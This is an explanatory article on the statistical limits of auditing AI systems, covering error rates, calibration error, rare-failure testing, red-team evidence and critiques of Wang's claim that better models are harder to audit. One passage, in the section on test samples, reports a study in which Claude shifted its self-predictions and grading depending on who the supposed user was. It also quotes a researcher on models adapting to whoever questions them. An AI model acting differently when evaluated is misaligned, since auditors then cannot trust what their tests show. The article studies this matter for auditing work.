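# Statistical limits on auditing AI systems as they become more capable

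## What does an auditor measure, and what would make it harder?

In an audit of an AI system, someone other than the system tries to establish a stated property of it, such as how often its answers are wrong. Auditors usually test the system on a sample of cases, check the outputs, and infer how it behaves on the cases nobody checked. The number of checked answers sets a statistical limit on how precise that inference can be, however skilled the auditor is.

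In 2026 several papers argued that the limit tightens as AI systems improve. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) states this most bluntly: "better models are harder to audit." Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "harder" means, and people often use the word to mean different things. A few statistical tools are enough to distinguish these meanings.

### Labels, error rates and the source of the cases

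Audits can cover much more than testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties should verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims, using evidence that includes governance records and staff interviews. The statistical question is narrower and starts from a property that a single number can express.

The simplest such number is the error rate, written ε (epsilon), which is the share of cases on which the system fails. To estimate it, the auditor needs labels, which are trusted verdicts on whether each output was right or acceptable. A label may come from an answer key, a physician, or a program that runs the code the system wrote. Running a system on another thousand cases usually costs little, but labeling the outputs is expensive, so the number that matters is m, the count of independently drawn cases that have labels.

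An error rate always depends on the sampling distribution, the rule that fixes which cases can come up and how often. (Textbooks also use the phrase for the spread of an estimate over repeated samples.) A medical chatbot might fail on 2% of licensing-exam questions and on 15% of the half-finished messages that worried parents send at night, and both figures would be correct. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, the score across the wider population of similar questions. Auditors nearly always want to know generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty about which questions happened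 to end up in the test.

### The standard error

Suppose a model's true error rate is 10%, and an auditor who does not know this labels 1,000 cases. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Each result has an average of 0.1. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which in general equals ε(1 − ε). Variances of independent results add up, so the count of failures has a variance of 1,000 × 0.09 = 90 and a standard deviation of √90, about 9.5. The auditor should expect 100 failures, give or take nine or ten. Dividing by 1,000 turns the count into a rate, whose typical error statisticians call the standard error:

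√(ε(1 − ε)/m) = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.0095

If an auditor finds 100 failures in 1,000 labeled cases, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of just under one percentage point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every test score. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from 8.1% to 11.9%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

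The formula assumes that the labels are independent. Reading-comprehension tests often violate this, since they include several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, which reduces precision as much as discarding about eight of every nine labels would.

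### Calibration

Many systems can attach a confidence to each answer, and an auditor may want to know whether those confidences are reliable. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

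The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often each confidence level occurs. In practice analysts sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the two averages in each bin. Here is the sum for 100 invented answers in three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
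|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075. Over all 100 answers, average confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 82%. These are close only because the model's underconfidence in the middle bin largely cancels its overconfidence in the other two. The ECE prevents this cancelling by using the absolute value of each gap.

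A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not mean a model is good. Pavlovic describes a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture with 70% confidence. If 70% of the pictures are cats, its ECE is zero. ECE also depends on the number of bins. In Pavlovic's nine-answer example, it is 0.104 with five bins, and recalculating with ten gives 0.176.

Unlike error rates, ECE also has the problem that taking absolute values turns noise into apparent miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model would get 12 of the 20 answers in the bottom bin right on average, but 10 or 14 would be unremarkable, and either would count as a gap. With the bins in the table, such a model would show an ECE of about 0.047 on average, so more than half of the 0.075 might be noise. Wang's main theorem is about how fast any method can reduce that noise as labels accumulate.

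### Two coins and the best possible method

Statisticians use the minimax risk to determine whether a better formula could get more out of the same labels. Each estimator has a largest average error across the possible worlds that the assumptions allow, and the minimax risk is the smallest of these largest errors. Oechtering, in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, writes it as an infimum over estimators of a supremum over possible worlds. The definition uses the worst case because an estimator that always answers "1%", without any data, is unbeatable whenever the error rate happens to be 1%.

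Minimax risk is hard to compute directly because it involves every possible estimator. The two-point argument, or Le Cam's method, avoids this difficulty by comparing two worlds that differ in the quantity of interest but produce nearly the same data. Han (2021), in *Lecture 7*, calls these two requirements separation and indistinguishability. An estimator that was accurate in both worlds would reveal which one the data came from, so if no test can tell the worlds apart, no estimator can be accurate in both.

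An auditor receives one of two coins and may toss it 100 times. One coin lands on "fail" 1% of the time and the other 2%. The best rule for telling which coin it is is to answer "2%" after two or more failures. The 1% coin produces that many failures in 26.4% of runs, and the 2% coin in 59.7%. The difference, about 33 points, is the total variation distance between the two cases, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 15* gives the best possible test's error probability as half of one minus that distance. Here that is a third, compared with a half for blind guessing. Han's version of the bound applies to estimates of the failure rate. For any method that uses 100 tosses, the average error in the worse of the two cases is at least 0.005 × 0.67, or about a third of a percentage point.

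To separate the coins reliably takes far more tosses. A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, gives the number for two failure rates p₀ and p₁:

m ≥ ((z√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²

With z = 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, an auditor needs about 1,550 tosses to tell a 1% coin from a 2% coin. Correcting for the fact that failures come in whole numbers raises this to about 1,650. In that many tosses, the 1% coin yields 16 or 17 failures on average and the 2% coin yields 33, so the auditor can set the cutoff at 24.

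Counting failures and setting a threshold is already the best way to tell the two coins apart from a given set of tosses. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which says that the best test compares how probable the data are in one world with how probable they are in the other. For the coins, each failure multiplies the ratio of these probabilities by 2 and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, so only the number of failures matters. A neural network given the same tosses could do no better. When both mistakes matter equally, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional, up to a constant, to the Hellinger divergence, which measures the gap between the worlds. For these coins it is about 0.00087, and one divided by that is about 1,150, which is the right order of magnitude. An auditor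 who wants to do better needs more tosses or some other kind of evidence.

More generally, the error rates in the two worlds are ε and ε + δ instead of 1% and 2%. When ε is small, each label provides roughly δ²/ε of evidence for telling the worlds apart, so m labels provide about mδ²/ε. The worlds therefore stay hard to distinguish until δ exceeds about √(ε/m), which is again the standard error, up to a constant. Wang's first theorem uses the same two worlds. Its model states a confidence of 1 − ε in both, so it is calibrated in the first and overconfident by δ in the second.

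### Several meanings of "harder"

The coins already show how two people can disagree about whether a better system is harder to audit. With the same 5% risks, and without the correction, telling a 10% failure rate from 11% takes about 10,200 tosses, against 1,550 for telling 1% from 2%. A one-point difference is easier to see in the more reliable coin. But telling 10% from 20% takes only about 130 tosses, so a doubling is much easier to see in the less reliable one. The table gives the same contrast for an auditor with 1,000 labels:

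| True error rate ε | Failures expected | Absolute precision (standard error) | Relative precision (standard error ÷ ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.0095 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0031 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 100% |

The last row is only a rough guide. A NIST rule of thumb is to use the bell-curve approximation behind such intervals only when at least five failures are expected, and this row has one expected failure. About 37% of auditors in that position would see no failures. The formula would then give them a standard error of zero, wrongly implying no uncertainty, so they would need a different calculation.

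Which kind of precision matters depends on the decision. A hospital that will accept any system with an error rate below 5% cares about absolute precision, and a better system makes its auditor's job easier, contrary to Wang's slogan. The slogan is right for a company that expects a billion queries a year. At ε = 0.001, the company faces a million failures a year, and its auditor's 1,000 labels leave that figure uncertain by about a million.

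The analysis so far assumes that m is fixed and every label is correct. In practice, each label may cost more as systems take on harder work. Checking a research-level proof, for example, may take a specialist days, so a fixed budget buys a smaller m. But harder tasks don't always cost more to label. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. The systems must answer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so no mathematician has to check the proofs by hand.

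Labels may also become less reliable than the system they are used to judge. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Such errors matter more as the system's own error rate falls. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 2% of cases. A system with a true error rate of 10% will appear to fail about 12% of the time, which is a tolerable distortion. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% will appear to fail about 2.1% of the time, and nearly all of its recorded failures will be mistakes in the key. More labels from the same key would make the estimate more precise but would not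 remove this bias.

Finally, the test sample may stop representing real use. The system or its users sometimes change after the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A model may also respond to cues that differ between tests and real work. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity of the supposed user. When the user was supposedly a well-known AI figure, Anthropic's Claude reported less confidence in predictions of its own behaviour, by 1.4 percentage points on average, and graded answers a little more harshly. These shifts are small, but they matter to an auditor because many alignment tests use invented names and companies, and even a small standard error doesn't account for the difference between an invented user and a real one.

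These questions became more important in practice in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. Krywko reported in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors were gaining this role before anyone had agreed on a standard for a rigorous audit, and that qualified people were scarce. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Zhong's co-authors, told the magazine that the field doesn't "really know how to solve" the problem of models that adapt to whoever is questioning them.

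## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

An auditor who checks 1,000 outputs and finds no failures can calculate how high the failure rate could be and still plausibly produce that result. The standard error doesn't help here because it comes out at zero. If the system fails on a share p of cases and the tests are independent, it passes each test with probability 1 − p and all m tests with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. A system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests in about one audit in 23,000, so the auditor can rule it out. A system with a 0.3% failure rate would pass them all in about one audit in twenty, which is the cutoff statisticians usually use.

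To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, then, the auditor needs enough clean tests to bring (1 − p)ᵐ down to 0.05:

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized it in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications. If 100 patients have had the operation without complications, the true complication rate could still be 3%.

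Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests with no failures. For 1 in 10,000 it takes 29,956, and for 1 in a million about 3 million. If labeling each test cost $10, the three audits would cost about $3,000, $300,000 and $30 million.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe. A system that is better than the auditor's limit may still not pass, by chance. If it fails half as often as the limit allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/p tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate must be about 58 times lower than the limit. An auditor can make good systems more likely to pass by deciding beforehand to allow one failure, but ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 473 tests instead of 299.

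### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

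In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test software to roughly this standard (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a program would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

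Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem, such as running a program faster than real time, which is sometimes possible. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would save no time. Testers also have to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. For language models, which developers can run in thousands of copies at once, checking the answers is the main obstacle.

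Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But testers can confirm independence only by waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system directly. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together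 far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. With a prior that represents near-ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another t. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must therefore test for a million hours or start with a favourable belief about the program. In one of their examples, an assessor reaches even odds after only 1,000 hours of testing, but the testing only raised the probability from 46% to 50%.

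*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Reported crashes are far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so the same test for crashes would require only 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the fleet could cover in a month.

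Real fleets will have some deaths, which raises the number of miles needed. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A test with an 80% chance of showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

Ten years before Wang's paper, Kalra and Paddock wrote that "as autonomous vehicles perform better, it becomes harder" to assess them accurately. This is true of estimating a death rate to a given relative precision, because the auditor needs to observe the same 96 deaths however rare they are, and rarer deaths take more miles to observe. But showing that a car is safer than human drivers gets easier as the car improves. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 1.1 billion miles to show this for a car with half the human death rate, a tenth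 of the miles needed for a car with a rate 20% lower than the human one.

Simulation can supply far more test miles than road driving. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the self-driving company Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. If the simulated miles were as good as real ones and included no deaths, the rule of three would put the death rate at least 36 times below that of human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their 1993 paper and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each result can be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought the 1993 paper had set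 a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

### What a clean red-team result is worth

AI developers face the same problem when they red-team a model, which means attacking it to provoke harmful outputs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much an auditor's beliefs should change when red-teaming finds no failures. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

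Kaur compares the possibility that a model produces harmful output on a share p of prompts with the possibility that it does so at a lower rate, rp. Kaur mostly sets r to one half, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The probability of a clean run of m prompts is (1 − p)ᵐ in the first case and (1 − rp)ᵐ in the second. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a clean run multiplies the odds that the model's rate is p rather than rp.

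AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an auditor uses it to judge whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, the chance of a run with no failures is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is about 1/14, so if the auditor initially considered the two rates equally likely, a run with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the candidate rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and half that, the chances of such a run are 94.9% and 97.4%. It would then lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49.3%, so it would provide almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

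The table shows how many clean prompts an auditor needs to support claims of different strengths when r is one half. The rule of three is in the middle because it does not use the second, safer rate.

| Harm rate p | Odds halve | 95% confidence (rule of three) | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
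| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds, given a fixed budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result possible is a clean run on as many prompts as the auditor can afford. If that number is M, and the auditor wants the odds to fall to a fraction τ of what they were, the lowest harm rate that testing can address is

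p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (M(1 − r))

If a test uses 100,000 prompts and only has to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. No affordable list of prompts is long enough for rarer harms, so Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other evidence.

The boundary is exact once M, r and τ are chosen, but it depends heavily on those choices. A regulator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, needs those odds to fall a hundredfold. The boundary then rises to about 1 in 11,000. If the safer model is only 10% safer instead of 50%, every prompt count except those in the rule-of-three column grows about fivefold. The scoring rule also matters, because a judge that flags borderline outputs too counts a more common event, which takes fewer prompts to rule out.

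Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one harmful output. On 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when p is about 1 in 750. For rarer harms the single failure is stronger evidence, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 26 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For more common harms the clean run is stronger, which Kaur presents as a sign that the framework is not biased against benchmarks.

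That second finding is less striking than it sounds. When p is 1%, the riskier model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is reassuring. Kaur notes that a single failure becomes reassuring once p reaches about 1 in 375. A clean run therefore outweighs a single incriminating failure only for harm rates between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. If the question is instead whether a model can produce some output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon, one reproducible example nearly settles it, and clean runs provide little evidence that the model can't.

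To see how current practice measures up, Kaur checked eight published test suites against these thresholds. The only fact about each suite that enters the calculation is its number of prompts, and the harm rates are assumptions. Here are the consequences for five of the suites:

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper limit after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Same, if 1 in 10,000 |
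|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 96% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate, and none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. They are worse at comparing models, because detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench would detect that drop only 23% of the time. The smallest and largest suites in the table don't measure harmful output. XSTest consists of 250 safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

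All these figures assume independent prompts that resemble real use. Benchmark writers often reword one template into a family of prompts, which are clustered in the same way as DROP's questions about a shared passage. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of just 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which is no longer enough to rule out a 1% harm rate. The correction is only approximate when there are no failures, but Kaur shows that clustering always makes a misleading run with no failures more likely.

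Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a problem on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Readers can calculate a range for the share of prompts that cause problems, from 0.3% to 3.1%, but not for the share of responses that are harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

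Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing. That company has an obvious interest in another of the paper's findings, that a skilled attack campaign can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. But the derivations are short enough for anyone to check, and the prompt counts in the first table follow directly from the formula.

### Starting from prior evidence

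Auditors usually know something about a system before they test it, which may include how its developers built it, what safeguards surround it and how similar systems have behaved. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge to reduce the number of tests needed, but it ordinarily requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could defend such a distribution in detail, and when testing finds no failures, those details can determine the result.

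Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others have developed, requires less prior information. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the assessor supplies three numbers: the engineers' target failure rate g, the confidence θ that they achieved it, and a lower limit on the failure rate that any real vehicle could have. Many prior distributions fit those numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

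After a run with no failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly g, the worst rate that still meets the target, and the rest just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. This is the two-coin problem again, with prior odds attached. Each clean mile multiplies the odds in favour of g by (1 − g)/(1 − p), and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of clean miles needed is

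m ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and g to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet g needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 50% confident needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The proportions are the same for an AI system. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor who is already 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in a million needs about 7,500 tests without a failure, instead of 30,000.

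The fourfold saving is useful, but it depends on the assessor's prior confidence. The assessor was already 90% sure that the car met a target much stricter than the claim under test, so the driving only had to raise confidence in the claim from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began 95% sure would not need any driving at all. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the target, however long the car drives without a failure, because the assessor has given no reason to believe one.

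A single failure can wipe out the reduction in test miles. To show a death rate of 4.12 per billion miles after one death, an assessor with the same 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian who starts with every rate equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The death changes the least favourable prior, which now puts the 90% at the lowest possible rate, set by Zhao and colleagues at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so observing one counts heavily against the system.

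Updating a system also creates a need for more testing, which matters for AI models because developers revise them every few months. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe. The new version must still drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor is relying on a belief about how the two versions compare, which is weaker than direct confidence in the new version. An assessor with equally good grounds for trusting the new version directly could ignore the old version's record and require only 69 million miles.

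These calculations assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that failure counts can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions when they combine different types of failure, even if an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, a count might not distinguish a safety monitor that brakes needlessly from one that fails to brake.

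Some statisticians think caution is the wrong aim. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It says the assessor should put everything known into the prior and report the full resulting uncertainty. Deliberately pessimistic figures can mislead when they feed into later decisions. For example, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the total more pessimistic than the 95% attached to each. An auditor who added up the limits for ten kinds of harm would badly overstate the likely total. The argument for candor is good when the prior rests on solid evidence, but an outside auditor has more reason to prefer the conservative estimate when the prior comes from a developer with a product to sell.

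Either way, someone has to justify the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car safely to a stop. A developer's track record is a weaker basis. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who began with no opinion should give a new product an 11 in 12 chance (about 92%) of meeting its target if ten earlier products made by the same method all met theirs. That would be enough for the fourfold saving, but only if the new product resembles the old ones and someone has established that all ten met their target, which is too strict for ordinary testing to confirm.

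## Is calibration harder to verify when a model makes fewer errors?

When failures are rare, a model's confidence scores can direct people to the few answers that need checking, provided the scores are reliable. Verifying them is harder than counting failures, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can differ at every level of confidence. In *The Verification Tax*, published in April 2026, Wang calculates how much harder. If an auditor has m labels and the model's error rate is ε, the typical error in the best possible estimate of the ECE is about

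(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Here L is the smoothness constant, the maximum rate at which the gap can change as confidence changes. If L is 1, two answers whose confidences differ by 0.05 have gaps that differ by at most 0.05. Wang calls the result the verification floor and argues from it that better models are harder to audit. The formula is roughly right for a given model with many labels, but the conclusion about better models requires confidence scores to be more widely spread than they are in accurate models.

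### Where the cube root comes from

Suppose a model's confidence scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and the auditor sorts them into B bins of equal width. Wide bins cause one kind of error, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. If the gap between confidence and accuracy changes at a rate of at most L, it changes by at most L/B within a bin of width 1/B, so cancelling can hide at most L/B.

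Narrow bins cause another kind, because each one holds few labels. A bin gets about m/B of them, and each label has a variance of about ε, so the measured gap in a bin has a standard error of about √(εB/m). In an ordinary average, the noise in different bins would largely cancel, but the ECE uses absolute values, so it adds up. The total error is then at most about

L/B + √(εB/m)

Using more bins shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and each is then (Lε/m)^(1/3).

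Wang's main example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 16% of them wrong, and Wang estimated L at 1.41. With these values, the best number of bins is about 56 and the floor is about 0.025. Halving the floor would take eight times as many labels, while halving a standard error would take four times as many.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024) had already derived the cube root, with explicit constants but without ε, in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. Their upper bound on the average error is (1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/m). With L = 1 and MMLU's 14,042 questions, the best choice is about 55 bins, which guarantees an average error of at most 0.11. They also showed that a binned ECE can be too high or too low on average, since wide bins lower it and noise raises it.

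Wang also credits Sun, Song and Hero's *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023), though Wang's bibliography lists it under a different title and gets two of their first names wrong. They studied how well an auditor can correct a model's confidences, which is a different task from measuring the ECE. Their squared error shrinks as m^(−2/3), so its square root shrinks as m^(−1/3), matching Wang's rate in m. Wang adds the dependence on ε and an argument that no method can beat the rate.

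### Could a method without bins do better?

Wang needs a separate proof that the rate can't be beaten, because Futami and Fujisawa based that claim on a textbook result about estimating a whole curve. The ECE is a single number, which is sometimes easier to estimate than the curve it summarizes. Wang uses a two-point argument in which each "point" is a family of random patterns instead of a coin.

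The proof assumes that a substantial share of the model's confidence scores lie in a window around 1 − ε, and divides that window into N narrow intervals. In each interval the model is slightly overconfident or underconfident, by as much as L allows. If the intervals are narrow enough, the noise in each is about as large as the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the auditor can't tell whether any one gap is positive or negative. Averaging over intervals doesn't help, because the positive and negative gaps cancel. The two families differ only in how large the gaps typically are, and noise nearly hides this difference. An auditor who can't tell the families apart can't estimate the ECE more precisely than the difference between their ECEs, which is about the size of the floor divided by a power of log m.

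Wang takes this idea from 1999 work on estimating the overall size of a curve, but the main proof doesn't reach the cube root. It limits the total evidence the N intervals may provide for telling the families apart. Carrying that limit through to the ECE cancels N and leaves only √(ε/m), the ordinary standard error. A second proof in the appendix has a different flaw. All of its patterns have the same ECE, so an auditor who always reported that value would never be wrong.

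The cube root therefore depends on a third derivation, which applies the 1999 theorem directly and keeps ε fixed as m grows. This derivation supports the formula for a given model with plenty of labels, but not for a series of models with ever smaller ε, which is the case that matters for Wang's slogan.

Even for one model, the cube-root rate is the worst case. In Wang's simulations, the error shrank that slowly only when the model switched many times between overconfidence and underconfidence as its confidence rose.

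### The transition near one failure

In Wang's first theorem, the calibration version of the two-coin problem, the auditor has the easier task of telling a calibrated model from one that is overconfident by δ. With m labels, the auditor gets about mδ²/ε of evidence. Wang calls verification meaningful when δ is about as large as ε. The evidence is then about mε, the number of failures the auditor expects to see.

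From this Wang derives "a sharp phase transition" at mε ≈ 1, below which no method can detect miscalibration. The scale is right, since the rule of three corresponds to mε ≈ 3, but the change is gradual. For the 1% and 2% coins, the best rule already does better than guessing at 100 tosses (mε = 1), but bringing both risks down to 5% takes 1,550 tosses (mε ≈ 15). A table in Wang's appendix gives a detection threshold of only 15 labels for a 1% error rate, or mε = 0.15. So the number of labels can increase a hundredfold between the point where Wang's bound stops ruling out detection and the point where detection is reliable.

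### Two answers for the cost of a better model

In absolute terms, a better model's calibration is easier to verify, because the floor falls as models improve. With the same questions and L, reducing the error rate from 16% to 2% would halve the floor. Wang predicts that the MMLU floor will fall to between 0.016 and 0.018 for the next generation of models.

Auditors can reasonably ask for relative precision, though, because a model's error rate limits how overconfident it can be. A model that is right 99.9% of the time and claims certainty every time is overconfident by 0.001 on average, the maximum possible at that accuracy. An auditor who measures its ECE to within 0.01 learns nothing about its overconfidence.

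Wang gives two answers for how fast the relative labeling requirement grows as the error rate ε falls. In the introduction, Wang says that the number of labels grows at least as fast as 1/ε². A later theorem, which Wang calls a scaling duality, gives 1/ε. If the error rate falls with model size N as N^(−α), the theorem implies that the number of labels grows as N^α, so capability and the labeling needed to verify it have "the same exponent in opposite directions". At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first answer gives a million labels and the second gives a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

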